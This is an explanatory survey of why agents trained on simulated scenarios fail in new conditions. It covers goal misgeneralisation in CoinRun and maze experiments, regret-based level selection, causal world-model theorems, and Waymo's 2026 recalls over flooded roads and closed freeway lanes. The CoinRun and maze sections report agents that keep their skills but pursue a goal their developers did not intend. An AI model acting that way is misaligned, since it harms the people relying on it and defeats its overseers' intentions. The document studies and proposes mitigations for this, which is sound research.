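Zhang and colleagues argue that more trajectories and more tasks make an agent better within one set of rules, but that it may fail when the rules change. An agent that encounters many sets of rules cannot rely on one fixed strategy, so it has to work out the current rules from what happens, as AdA did with hidden rules about objects.

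A program can have new code or a new appearance and still behave exactly as before, so Zhang and colleagues define the difference between two environments, $E$ and $E'$, by what an agent could detect:

$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E),\ P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E')\big)$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is everything the agent observes and does over $H$ steps, $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\Pi$ is a set of policies for probing the environments. If every policy in $\Pi$ produces the same distribution of records in both environments, the distance is zero and the second environment adds no variety.

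The definition rules out superficial variety but gives no way to tell which differences are worth having. Two corridors with slightly different friction are a positive distance apart, so ordinary domain randomisation satisfies the definition. Zhang and colleagues ask for "meaningfully different" rules, but someone still has to judge which differences are meaningful.

Their position paper relies on argument and on other groups' systems. The evidence from AdA and the regression experiments fits its case reasonably well, since in both, enough variety produced a procedure that worked on new tasks. An experiment on language agents needs training and test environments with different rules. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses this design. It trains a language model over repeated attempts at games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests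 it on others, such as Mastermind and a maze, where a strategy carried over from the training games would not work. Still, a language model has probably read about Mastermind, so ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar environments, is a stricter test.

The kind of novelty in such a test depends on where the new rules come from. If one program or world model generates both the training and the test environments, the agent mostly encounters new combinations of familiar elements. It may also learn patterns specific to the generator. For example, if every simulated program reports an error when something goes wrong, an agent can learn that no error message means success, and then fail when a real program has an error without reporting one.

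## Why varied training leaves gaps

An agent that treats a missing error message as a sign of success has learned a rule that nothing in its training contradicted. Gaps like this have at least four causes. The simulator may never vary something that matters. A limited set of scenarios may teach a policy to act on its best guess without checking it. The training data may not show what causes what. And developers normally fix the policy's goal, actions and reward in advance.

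### A coin that never moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, now one of the Procgen games, to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The levels vary widely in difficulty, but the coin is always at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on new levels with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, running to the end had always earned the same reward as going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new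 situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Falling into a pit or getting stuck would instead be a failure of capability.

The score alone can hide the fault, because the coin is often on the agent's path. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.1% of test levels. A baseline agent, used to measure how often a player picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive.

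It is also hard to predict which rule an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two parts, a policy that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward during training. The same training taught the two parts different rules. When the team made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the critic gave the highest value to standing beside the wall, where the coin had always been, but the policy kept going right, straight through the wall, in all 114 runs that reached it.

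Variety did not prevent this fault and may have been necessary for it. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent trained with too little variety memorises sequences of moves and fails altogether in new levels. An agent can pursue the wrong goal competently in new levels only if its skills work there. They consider this more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to explain one way AI models could acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

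Moving the coin during training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing it randomly in only 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level. But the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the corner of a maze, and gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

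Sometimes training does not determine which goal is right. In another maze, the reward during training was always a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake if the developers wanted lines, but nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when training fits two substantially different goals equally well, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one outside training.

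### Searching for levels that reveal the wrong goal

Developers may not know which 2% of levels to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) presents a way to find them automatically using regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's own. In the paper's main example, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. Only the few levels with the cheese elsewhere show whether the mouse has learned to find cheese or to go to the corner.

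They first prove that ordinary training can miss the difference. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are revealing. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the best possible return in the other levels and loses at most 1 in each revealing level, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training stops once a policy's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can stop at this mouse's policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The same mouse would do badly in mazes where the cheese is usually outside the corner.

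Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret under the worst possible mixture of levels, $\Lambda$:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \Lambda}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi, c)\big]$$

If a mouse ignores the cheese, the worst mixture of levels for it consists entirely of levels that reveal this failure, so training on that mixture gives it plenty of practice at them, however rare they were originally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this kind of training is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of levels the simulator can produce.

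Existing methods only approximate this. The team compared domain randomisation with two methods that select levels by estimated regret, level replay and ACCEL, in three maze games:

- **Cheese in the corner.** Domain randomisation produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were revealing. Both regret-based methods produced the right one at 1%, and some versions did so at even lower shares.
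- **Cheese on a dish.** Most training levels had the cheese and a dish in the same place, so an agent could learn to look for the dish. Here domain randomisation needed only about 1%.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Most training levels had ten chests and three keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but in the revealing levels keys were plentiful and chests scarce. Domain randomisation again needed about 10%, and ACCEL with its usual sort of regret estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

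The failure in the third game came from the regret estimate, which used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level. The agent rarely got high returns by chance when there were few chests, so the estimate missed much of the regret. The mazes were small enough for the team to calculate the exact best return. With that return, ACCEL worked in all three games at every positive share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Rutherford and colleagues likewise found that regret is a good guide to useful levels but that the usual estimates of it are poor.

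The method's main limit is that level replay has nothing to select when no training level is revealing. ACCEL could still succeed if its random edits moved the cheese out of the corner, but they can do this only if the simulator has a variable for the cheese's position. Similarly, the delivery robot's simulator might always put the recipient at the end of the corridor. A robot that drives to the end would then have zero regret in every corridor the simulator can produce, so no search through those corridors would find anything wrong.

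Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that developers can train on revealing levels once they find them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Where no such level is available, they suggest other approaches may be necessary, such as having the agent recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert. OMNI-EPIC's language model might add the missing variable, but only if it happened to write a task with the recipient somewhere else.

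### Why a policy can repeat a wrong answer

A policy can also fail in new scenarios of exactly the type it trained on. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021). The agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong guess and has to guess again about the same picture. The run ends when it guesses correctly.

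With the training pictures, the best policy is to give the right answer immediately, and standard reinforcement learning learns this policy. With new pictures, the policy is sometimes wrong, and because the picture does not change after a mistake, it repeats the same wrong answer until the run ends. Ghosh and colleagues compared this policy with two simple alternatives, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but the standard policy did worst on new pictures.

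To see how much this can matter, suppose a new picture is 70% likely to be a shirt, 20% likely to be a coat and 10% likely to be a dress, and the agent has at most 20 guesses.

| Strategy | Memory of earlier guesses? | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | No | 6.0 |
| Guess at random, with suitable probabilities | No | 1.6 |
| Try shirt, then coat, then dress | Yes | 0.4 |

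The random strategy uses the best probabilities for an agent without memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that these are proportional to the square root of each label's chance of being right. If the agent were certain of the label, all three strategies would be identical, so once the network has become certain of the labels in its training set, training does not favour one strategy over another.

Ghosh and colleagues explain the failure in terms of what the agent can't know. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the training scenarios reveal. Many possible environments, $\mathcal{M}$, agree with $\mathcal{D}$ but differ in scenarios the agent has not encountered. In the guessing game, they would assign different labels to new pictures. The agent's expected return at test time is its average over these environments, weighted by how probable each one is given the training:

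$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal{M}$. In effect, each test run starts by drawing one environment, and the agent has to act without knowing which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. "Epistemic" means that the missing information is a gap in the agent's knowledge, which can exist even when the picture clearly shows a coat.

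The best policy for this problem may include actions that are not the best choice in any single environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so looking through windows only lowers its score. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look. The delivery robot learned to test the floor because it could not see how slippery the floor was through its camera, even in training. The zookeeper has no reason to learn to look through windows, because in training it could always find the otters from the map.

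More scenarios help, because with enough zoos the robot would read almost any map correctly and would no longer benefit from checking. A different training method can help when scenarios are limited. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different but overlapping samples of the same levels, discouraged them from disagreeing, and combined them so that an action remained possible if any one of the four favoured it. In tests on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, the combined policy did better on new levels than a standard one in three games and about equally well in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard policy ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from, but the combined policy did not.

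Language models trained to solve problems by reinforcement learning have a similar difficulty. According to *Beyond Markovian* (2025), the standard method favours policies that answer without reconsidering, because correcting a step takes extra words and doesn't help a policy that can already produce the right answer. Training the model to do well while it is still uncertain which problem it faces makes reconsidering worthwhile. This remedy still depends on which possibilities the training method takes into account, and the model may never consider those the method leaves out.

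### Causes that training data do not reveal

Suppose the robot's simulator has a yellow warning sign in every corridor with a slippery floor and nowhere else. The robot learns to slow down at signs, so in a real building it skids on a wet floor after someone takes the sign away. The training runs fit equally well with the explanation that people put out signs because floors are slippery and the explanation that signs make floors slippery, but only the first correctly predicts what happens when someone moves a sign.

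Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe the environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. They consider changes that set or shift a variable directly, such as removing the sign or drying the floor. They prove that an agent that still makes near-optimal decisions after every such change, and after random mixtures of them, must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. The model's errors shrink towards zero as the agent's regret does.

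The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, an agent may move fast if the floor was definitely dried and slowly if it was definitely wetted. As the chance that the floor was dried rather than wetted rises from 0 to 1, the agent switches from slow to fast at a point that depends on the probabilities linking the variables. Enough of these switching points determine which variables cause which, and how strongly.

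Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to learn how the treatment alters their risks, so to assess them well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do as well.

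The theorem assumes that the agent's decision cannot alter the things that determine the outcome. This suits diagnosis but excludes driving and most work by robots, though Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such tasks. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed, which makes the result stronger, because an agent that has to discover the change needs at least as much causal knowledge. Finally, the theorem assumes that the set of variables stays the same, so it does not cover new factors.

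This theorem can support either side of the dispute about scenario-based training. If a learner cannot tell from its training data whether wet floors lead to signs or signs cause wet floors, it cannot be robust to every change to signs and floors, however large its network, unless it gets the answer from another source. But the theorem applies to any agent, however it was trained, so if varied scenarios produce an agent that is robust to enough changes, that agent must have learned what causes what. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any known change of this type.

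Simulators have an advantage over recordings because a program can separate cause from coincidence, for example by putting signs in dry corridors and leaving them out of wet ones. Moving the coin in CoinRun did the same. In recordings, hidden factors may influence both the choice of action and the outcome, as *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) explains. A model can then predict accurately what usually follows an action and still be wrong about the action's effect. For instance, if drivers often brake because of hazards that the cameras miss, a world model trained on the recordings might learn that braking makes collisions more likely.

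### What agents with many goals must know

An agent may also need to handle new goals in a familiar environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. They show how to extract these predictions by asking the agent to choose between goals.

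Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and the delivery robot is about to push it ten times. An experimenter lets the robot choose between two goals, having the door open at most $k$ times or having it open more than $k$ times, and the robot's first action shows which it has chosen. For $k = 6$, the chances are 35% and 65%, so a competent robot picks the second goal. For $k = 7$, they are 62% and 38%, so it picks the first. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the robot's behaviour reflects a probability of about 0.7, even if nobody can find that number in its network.

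The precision depends on how many steps, $n$, the agent's goals can have and on its failure rate, $\delta$, which is how far its chance of success may fall short of the best possible, as a proportion. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the extracted one, then:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.23 for goals of 10 steps, 0.07 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000 steps. Long plans therefore require an accurate model. An agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't need one. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could learn anything about these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent were perfect.

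The proof assumes that the agent's policy has no randomness and that its environment is finite, fully observable, and has fixed rules and no irreversible steps. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see everything, and to agents that can achieve fewer goals.

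Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents are better at some tasks than others. They prove that if a policy is imperfect and responds only to the current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will fail more often than that on some sufficiently long goal. A guarantee that covers every goal is therefore unrealistic. They propose certifying particular steps instead. A delivery robot with an accurate model of doors but a poor one of lifts, for example, could be reliable on any route without lifts.

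These theorems suggest that scenario-based training can produce more than habits. A policy that achieves enough different goals contains a model of its environment, whether or not its developers built one in. Richens and colleagues caution that they have proved only that the model is present in the policy's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent also needs more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to pursue new goals in the same one. For example, a robot could carry out every errand in a building without its behaviour revealing whether wet floors cause warning signs or the reverse.

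### Fixed goals, actions and rewards

In standard reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward and the list of actions before training begins. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the assumption that an agent learns by finding a solution to a task and can then stop. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the same pattern in language agents, which normally choose every action to earn the reward for the current task and do not explore for the sake of exploring.

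On this argument, the delivery robot has two problems when it reaches the notice on the door. Training has never rewarded it for proposing a goal such as finding another entrance. And its policy may go directly from camera image to steering angle, without comparing where different actions would lead.

Information theory provides some support for the idea that varied training leaves gaps. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much a policy that is optimal for one reward reveals about its environment. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, and every possible environment equally likely beforehand, the policy reveals exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment would specify 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore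 perform perfectly at one goal with only a small part of the knowledge that other goals might require. It might learn more than its policy reveals, but maximizing the reward doesn't require it to.

The argument is weaker when the new goal is only a step towards the old one. The robot's goal is still to deliver the parcel, and going to another entrance is a way of doing so. A planner with an accurate world model could find that route without any reward for reaching entrances because, as Richens and colleagues note, such a model is enough to work out good behaviour for any well-defined goal.

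An agent can also learn to plan without a built-in planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, from reward alone. The researchers found representations of plans inside its network that predicted the long-term effects of its actions. When they altered these representations, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The agent also performed better with extra computing time before moving, as a planner would. This is direct evidence that practice can teach an agent to compare outcomes, although the goal in Sokoban is always the same.

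A planner that generates its own targets may choose bad ones. Zhao argues that a component that rejects unreachable targets also reduces goal misgeneralisation, since some of the targets it rejects will be wrong goals. But the end of a CoinRun level is reachable, so this check would not have stopped the agents from running there.

Language models can also propose goals. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent explores a set of software tools, then writes its own training scenarios, each a task with a program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) chose its own tasks when no user gave it one, and solved them very well, although the underlying model had probably never been trained to generate tasks. It sometimes set itself the same task in the next run because it had not recorded that the task was done.

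In both cases, people had told the agent to come up with tasks. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether language agents start to create, experiment or play without being asked, in a world that did not exist when the models were trained. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that such agents may also choose goals differently from people. A fixed goal is therefore part of the usual training set-up, but not every system that learns from scenarios has one. Coping with a goal that someone else supplies is also much less demanding than inventing a good one.

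### Which gaps more scenarios can close

More scenarios can fix the coin problem if the simulator can move the coin. Which scenarios are used matters more than how many. Training on 100,000 levels with the coin in a fixed place taught the agent the wrong goal, but moving the coin in a small share of those levels would probably have taught it the right one. More scenarios can also fix confusion between causes and coincidences if the simulator can vary the sign and the floor separately.

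Both remedies reduce overconfidence. More scenarios reduce the number of wrong guesses, and the regression experiments showed that with enough tasks a network may switch from memorising to a general method. But some wrong guesses will remain, and if a standard policy never makes them in training, it isn't trained to handle them well. Handling them well requires a learner with memory and a training method that accounts for the learner's uncertainty.

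A single fixed reward is harder to compensate for, because adding corridors with the same reward does little to teach the robot what other goals would require. Developers can also vary the goals, as in XLand, or give the robot a world model and a planner.

A factor that nobody has listed is the hardest to handle, because neither more scenarios from the same simulator nor a better learning algorithm can supply the missing information. The robot has to get it from another source, either before it starts work (from human writing, for example) or while working, by trying something or asking someone.

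## Rare events in automated driving

Driverless taxis are the largest public trial of systems that train on simulated scenarios. Their developers can list most of the conditions that matter on a road, from rain to roadworks, but these conditions combine in more ways than anyone can simulate. Some of the most dangerous combinations are so rare that a car could drive for years without meeting them. In 2026 Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet more than once over such situations, and the public recall records describe fairly precisely what the cars did.

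### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose a simulator describes each driving scenario with 20 variables, such as rainfall, light, road surface and the speed of the car ahead, and each variable has five possible values. The number of combinations is:

$$5^{20} = 95{,}367{,}431{,}640{,}625$$

If each of these 95 trillion scenarios took one second to compute, a single computer would need about 3 million years to run them all. Running 38,400 at once, as GIGAFLOW did, would still take nearly 80 years.

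Test engineers often settle for pairwise coverage, which means choosing tests so that every value of each variable appears at least once with every value of every other variable. With three variables of two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Road | Light | Cyclist ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Dark | Yes |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Yes |
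| 4 | Wet | Dark | No |

The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. The 20 variables form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations to cover. One test covers 190 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and 45 are enough.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. None of the four tests in the small table has a cyclist on a wet road in the dark, so a car that brakes too late only in that situation would pass them all. With 20 variables there are 142,500 combinations of three values, and 45 tests can include at most 51,300 of them, or 36%.

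Ordinary software may not need a test for every possible combination of conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that none of the failures they examined required more than six conditions to occur together, and most required far fewer. If each variable has five possible values, covering every combination of six variables would take at least 15,625 tests, which is manageable in simulation. But driving also depends on timing. A pedestrian who steps out half a second later creates a different scenario, and testing only five values per variable leaves out all the values in between. Even a complete set of tests covers only the variables on the list. It also doesn't show how often each combination occurs on real roads, so it cannot produce a crash rate.

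### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Real roads include variables that no scenario designer listed, and every situation occurs at its natural frequency. But the worst events are very rare, so examples of them accumulate slowly.

Suppose a car has a constant rate of $\lambda$ fatal crashes per mile, and that each crash is independent of the others. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

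$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes when none has occurred. After $n$ miles with no fatal crash, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$ per mile, because at any higher rate the chance of having no fatal crash would have been less than 5%.

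American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report by the US research organisation RAND, calculates that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

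Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars over that distance, the rule of three would only show a rate below 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and that limit is still above the human rate. The same distance provides much more evidence about less severe crashes. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries for human drivers at 77 per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million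 miles without a reported injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than theirs.

Both assumptions behind the rule are doubtful for a real fleet. Developers keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are only partial evidence about a new one. Crashes and near misses may not be independent, since every car runs the same software and can make the same mistake at the same place.

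### The curse of rarity

Rarity is a problem for training as well as for testing. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that dangerous events are so uncommon in ordinary driving that most of the available data contain hardly any information about them. They distinguish this "curse of rarity" from the better-known long tail, the apparently endless variety of odd things that can happen on a road. Developers already expect cars to cut in too closely, for example, but there may still be too few dangerous examples to learn from.

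The arithmetic is discouraging. If an event occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the typical relative error of an estimate from $N$ runs is about:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Estimating the rate of a one-in-a-million event with an error of 10% requires 100 million runs. Training a learning algorithm is similarly difficult, because nearly all of its runs end well whatever the policy does. Liu and Feng suggest, among other remedies, enriching the training data with rare events and building systems that generalise and reason better.

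### Making dangerous encounters common

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations, so that they could test for rare crashes without waiting for them to happen by chance. A model built from recordings of human driving gives the normal probability of each manoeuvre. A neural network learns when a nearby vehicle should do something risky, such as cutting in, and makes that manoeuvre more likely then. At other times the traffic drives normally.

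The crashes in such a test are far too frequent, so the method corrects for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a run $x$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate is:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in run } i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one normal run in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 2% of these. A million normal runs would contain about two crashes. If the test makes the cut-in happen in one run in ten, 10,000 runs contain about 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash is counted as a thousandth of a crash, because the test made the cut-in a thousand times more likely. This gives 0.02 crashes per 10,000 runs, which is again two per million, but with a hundredth of the runs and less random error.

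The curse of rarity also makes it hard to train the network to choose these moments, since nothing dangerous is possible at most points in a drive. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the remaining critical ones together, an approach broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's filtering. They tested the method with a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, feeding simulated traffic into the car's software. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with normal traffic. If the same speed-up applied to fatal crashes, which they did not show, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000.

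The correction is only as accurate as the model of normal traffic. It can make rare cut-ins common and still give the right rate, but it cannot produce a flooded road or a closed lane if the model contains neither. It also would not help if the recordings had too few drunk drivers.

### Simulation and automated review at Waymo

Waymo uses simulation for both ordinary driving and what it calls the "one in a million" events that its fleet meets every week. It considers replaying recorded traffic insufficient. If the tested car brakes for a vehicle that swerves across three lanes, the car behind continues as it did in the recording and may drive straight through the tested car. In closed-loop simulation, other road users respond to the tested car, so braking has roughly the same consequences as on a road. Reinforcement learning needs those realistic consequences to reward the right choice. The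 Waymo World Model can generate simulated sensor data for such scenes.

Waymo built an automated critic to look for undesirable behaviour because people cannot watch all the driving. It reviews the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, as well as tens of billions of simulated miles, and engineers concentrate on the hardest cases. It checks safety, obedience to traffic law, and comfort, such as how sharply the car brakes. Waymo keeps the critic separate from the driving software, which would otherwise in effect be evaluating itself. But the critic can only flag behaviour that it has some way of recognising as bad, so a hazard the developers never thought about may be missing from the critic as well as from the simulator.

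Each Waymo car also has a separate AI system that checks every path the driving software proposes against the limits of physics and traffic law. It is supposed to block any path that breaks those limits or risks a collision. Waymo published this description in August, before some of its most serious trouble on freeways.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to TTNews. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it.

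Manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, which publishes their reports. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which vehicles on faster roads tend to slow but not stop when they detect a lane that may be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which had the defect.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could operate, using weather controls and map changes to make them less likely to encounter a flood on a fast road. This reduces the risk but does not change what a car does once it reaches the water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, required an amended report describing that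 remedy. No amended report appears to have become public by early December.

In this incident, the car detected the water on the real road but failed to respond correctly. Flooding was not missing from the scenario space, since Waymo had published a simulated flooded street in February. A delivery robot would fail in the same way if it recognised that there was a notice on a door and pushed the door anyway.

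It is unclear why the car went on, because the report leaves the space for the cause blank. The software may have learned to slow down for standing water rather than stop, because most of it is shallow. Or it may have given too much weight to the danger of being hit from behind if it stopped on a fast road. The second explanation would account for why the recall concerns only faster roads, but nothing in the report confirms it.

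Public documents also do not show what the system trained on, so Waymo may have used its simulated floods for training, or only for testing or demonstration. The incident therefore leaves open whether practice with floods would have taught the car to stop. It does show that a car may not respond sensibly to a hazard even when its developer can simulate the hazard and the car can detect it.

### Closed freeway lanes

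Cones and closure signs are much more common than floods, and Waymo had trouble with them for longer. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 entries into freeway work zones, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, before the June recall of 3,871 vehicles.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs closing a ramp and drove past them. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to failing to recognise the work zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Wrong priorities are a separate fault from poor recognition, because a car might identify the cones correctly and still use the closed lane to avoid another hazard.

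Waymo's remedy addressed both problems. New software improved recognition of work zones, ranked them more appropriately against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might already be in one. Ghosh and colleagues found that standard training leaves a policy poorly prepared for its own mistakes, and slowing down guards against that weakness. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a work zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all the driverless vehicles had the new software.

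The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of incidents from the new recall report, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes an update that Waymo made in between. The whole sequence in 2026 was as follows:

| Date | Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until the cars could respond better to closures |
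| 18 May | 7 in the Bay Area | New limits, then the software remedy in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | An update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | A halt to freeway driving, and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then also stopped using freeways in other states. The company was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall in late November, according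 to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

In another, stranger incident on 6 November, police cars on a San Francisco freeway were holding back the traffic behind them when a Waymo car tried to overtake, Rivers reports. It drove briefly onto the shoulder until the police blocked it. Police cars, slow traffic and an open shoulder are all familiar to a driving system, but to respond correctly it had to infer why the police were driving slowly.

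The second November recall concerned traffic that police or emergency workers direct by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A person would normally assume that the officer was still there and the instruction still applied. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November. In August, Waymo had said that vision-language models, which learn from images and text, could help its cars understand things such as an officer's hand signals. A car evidently also needs to keep track of a person it can no longer see, though Waymo has not said whether a failure to do so was the cause.

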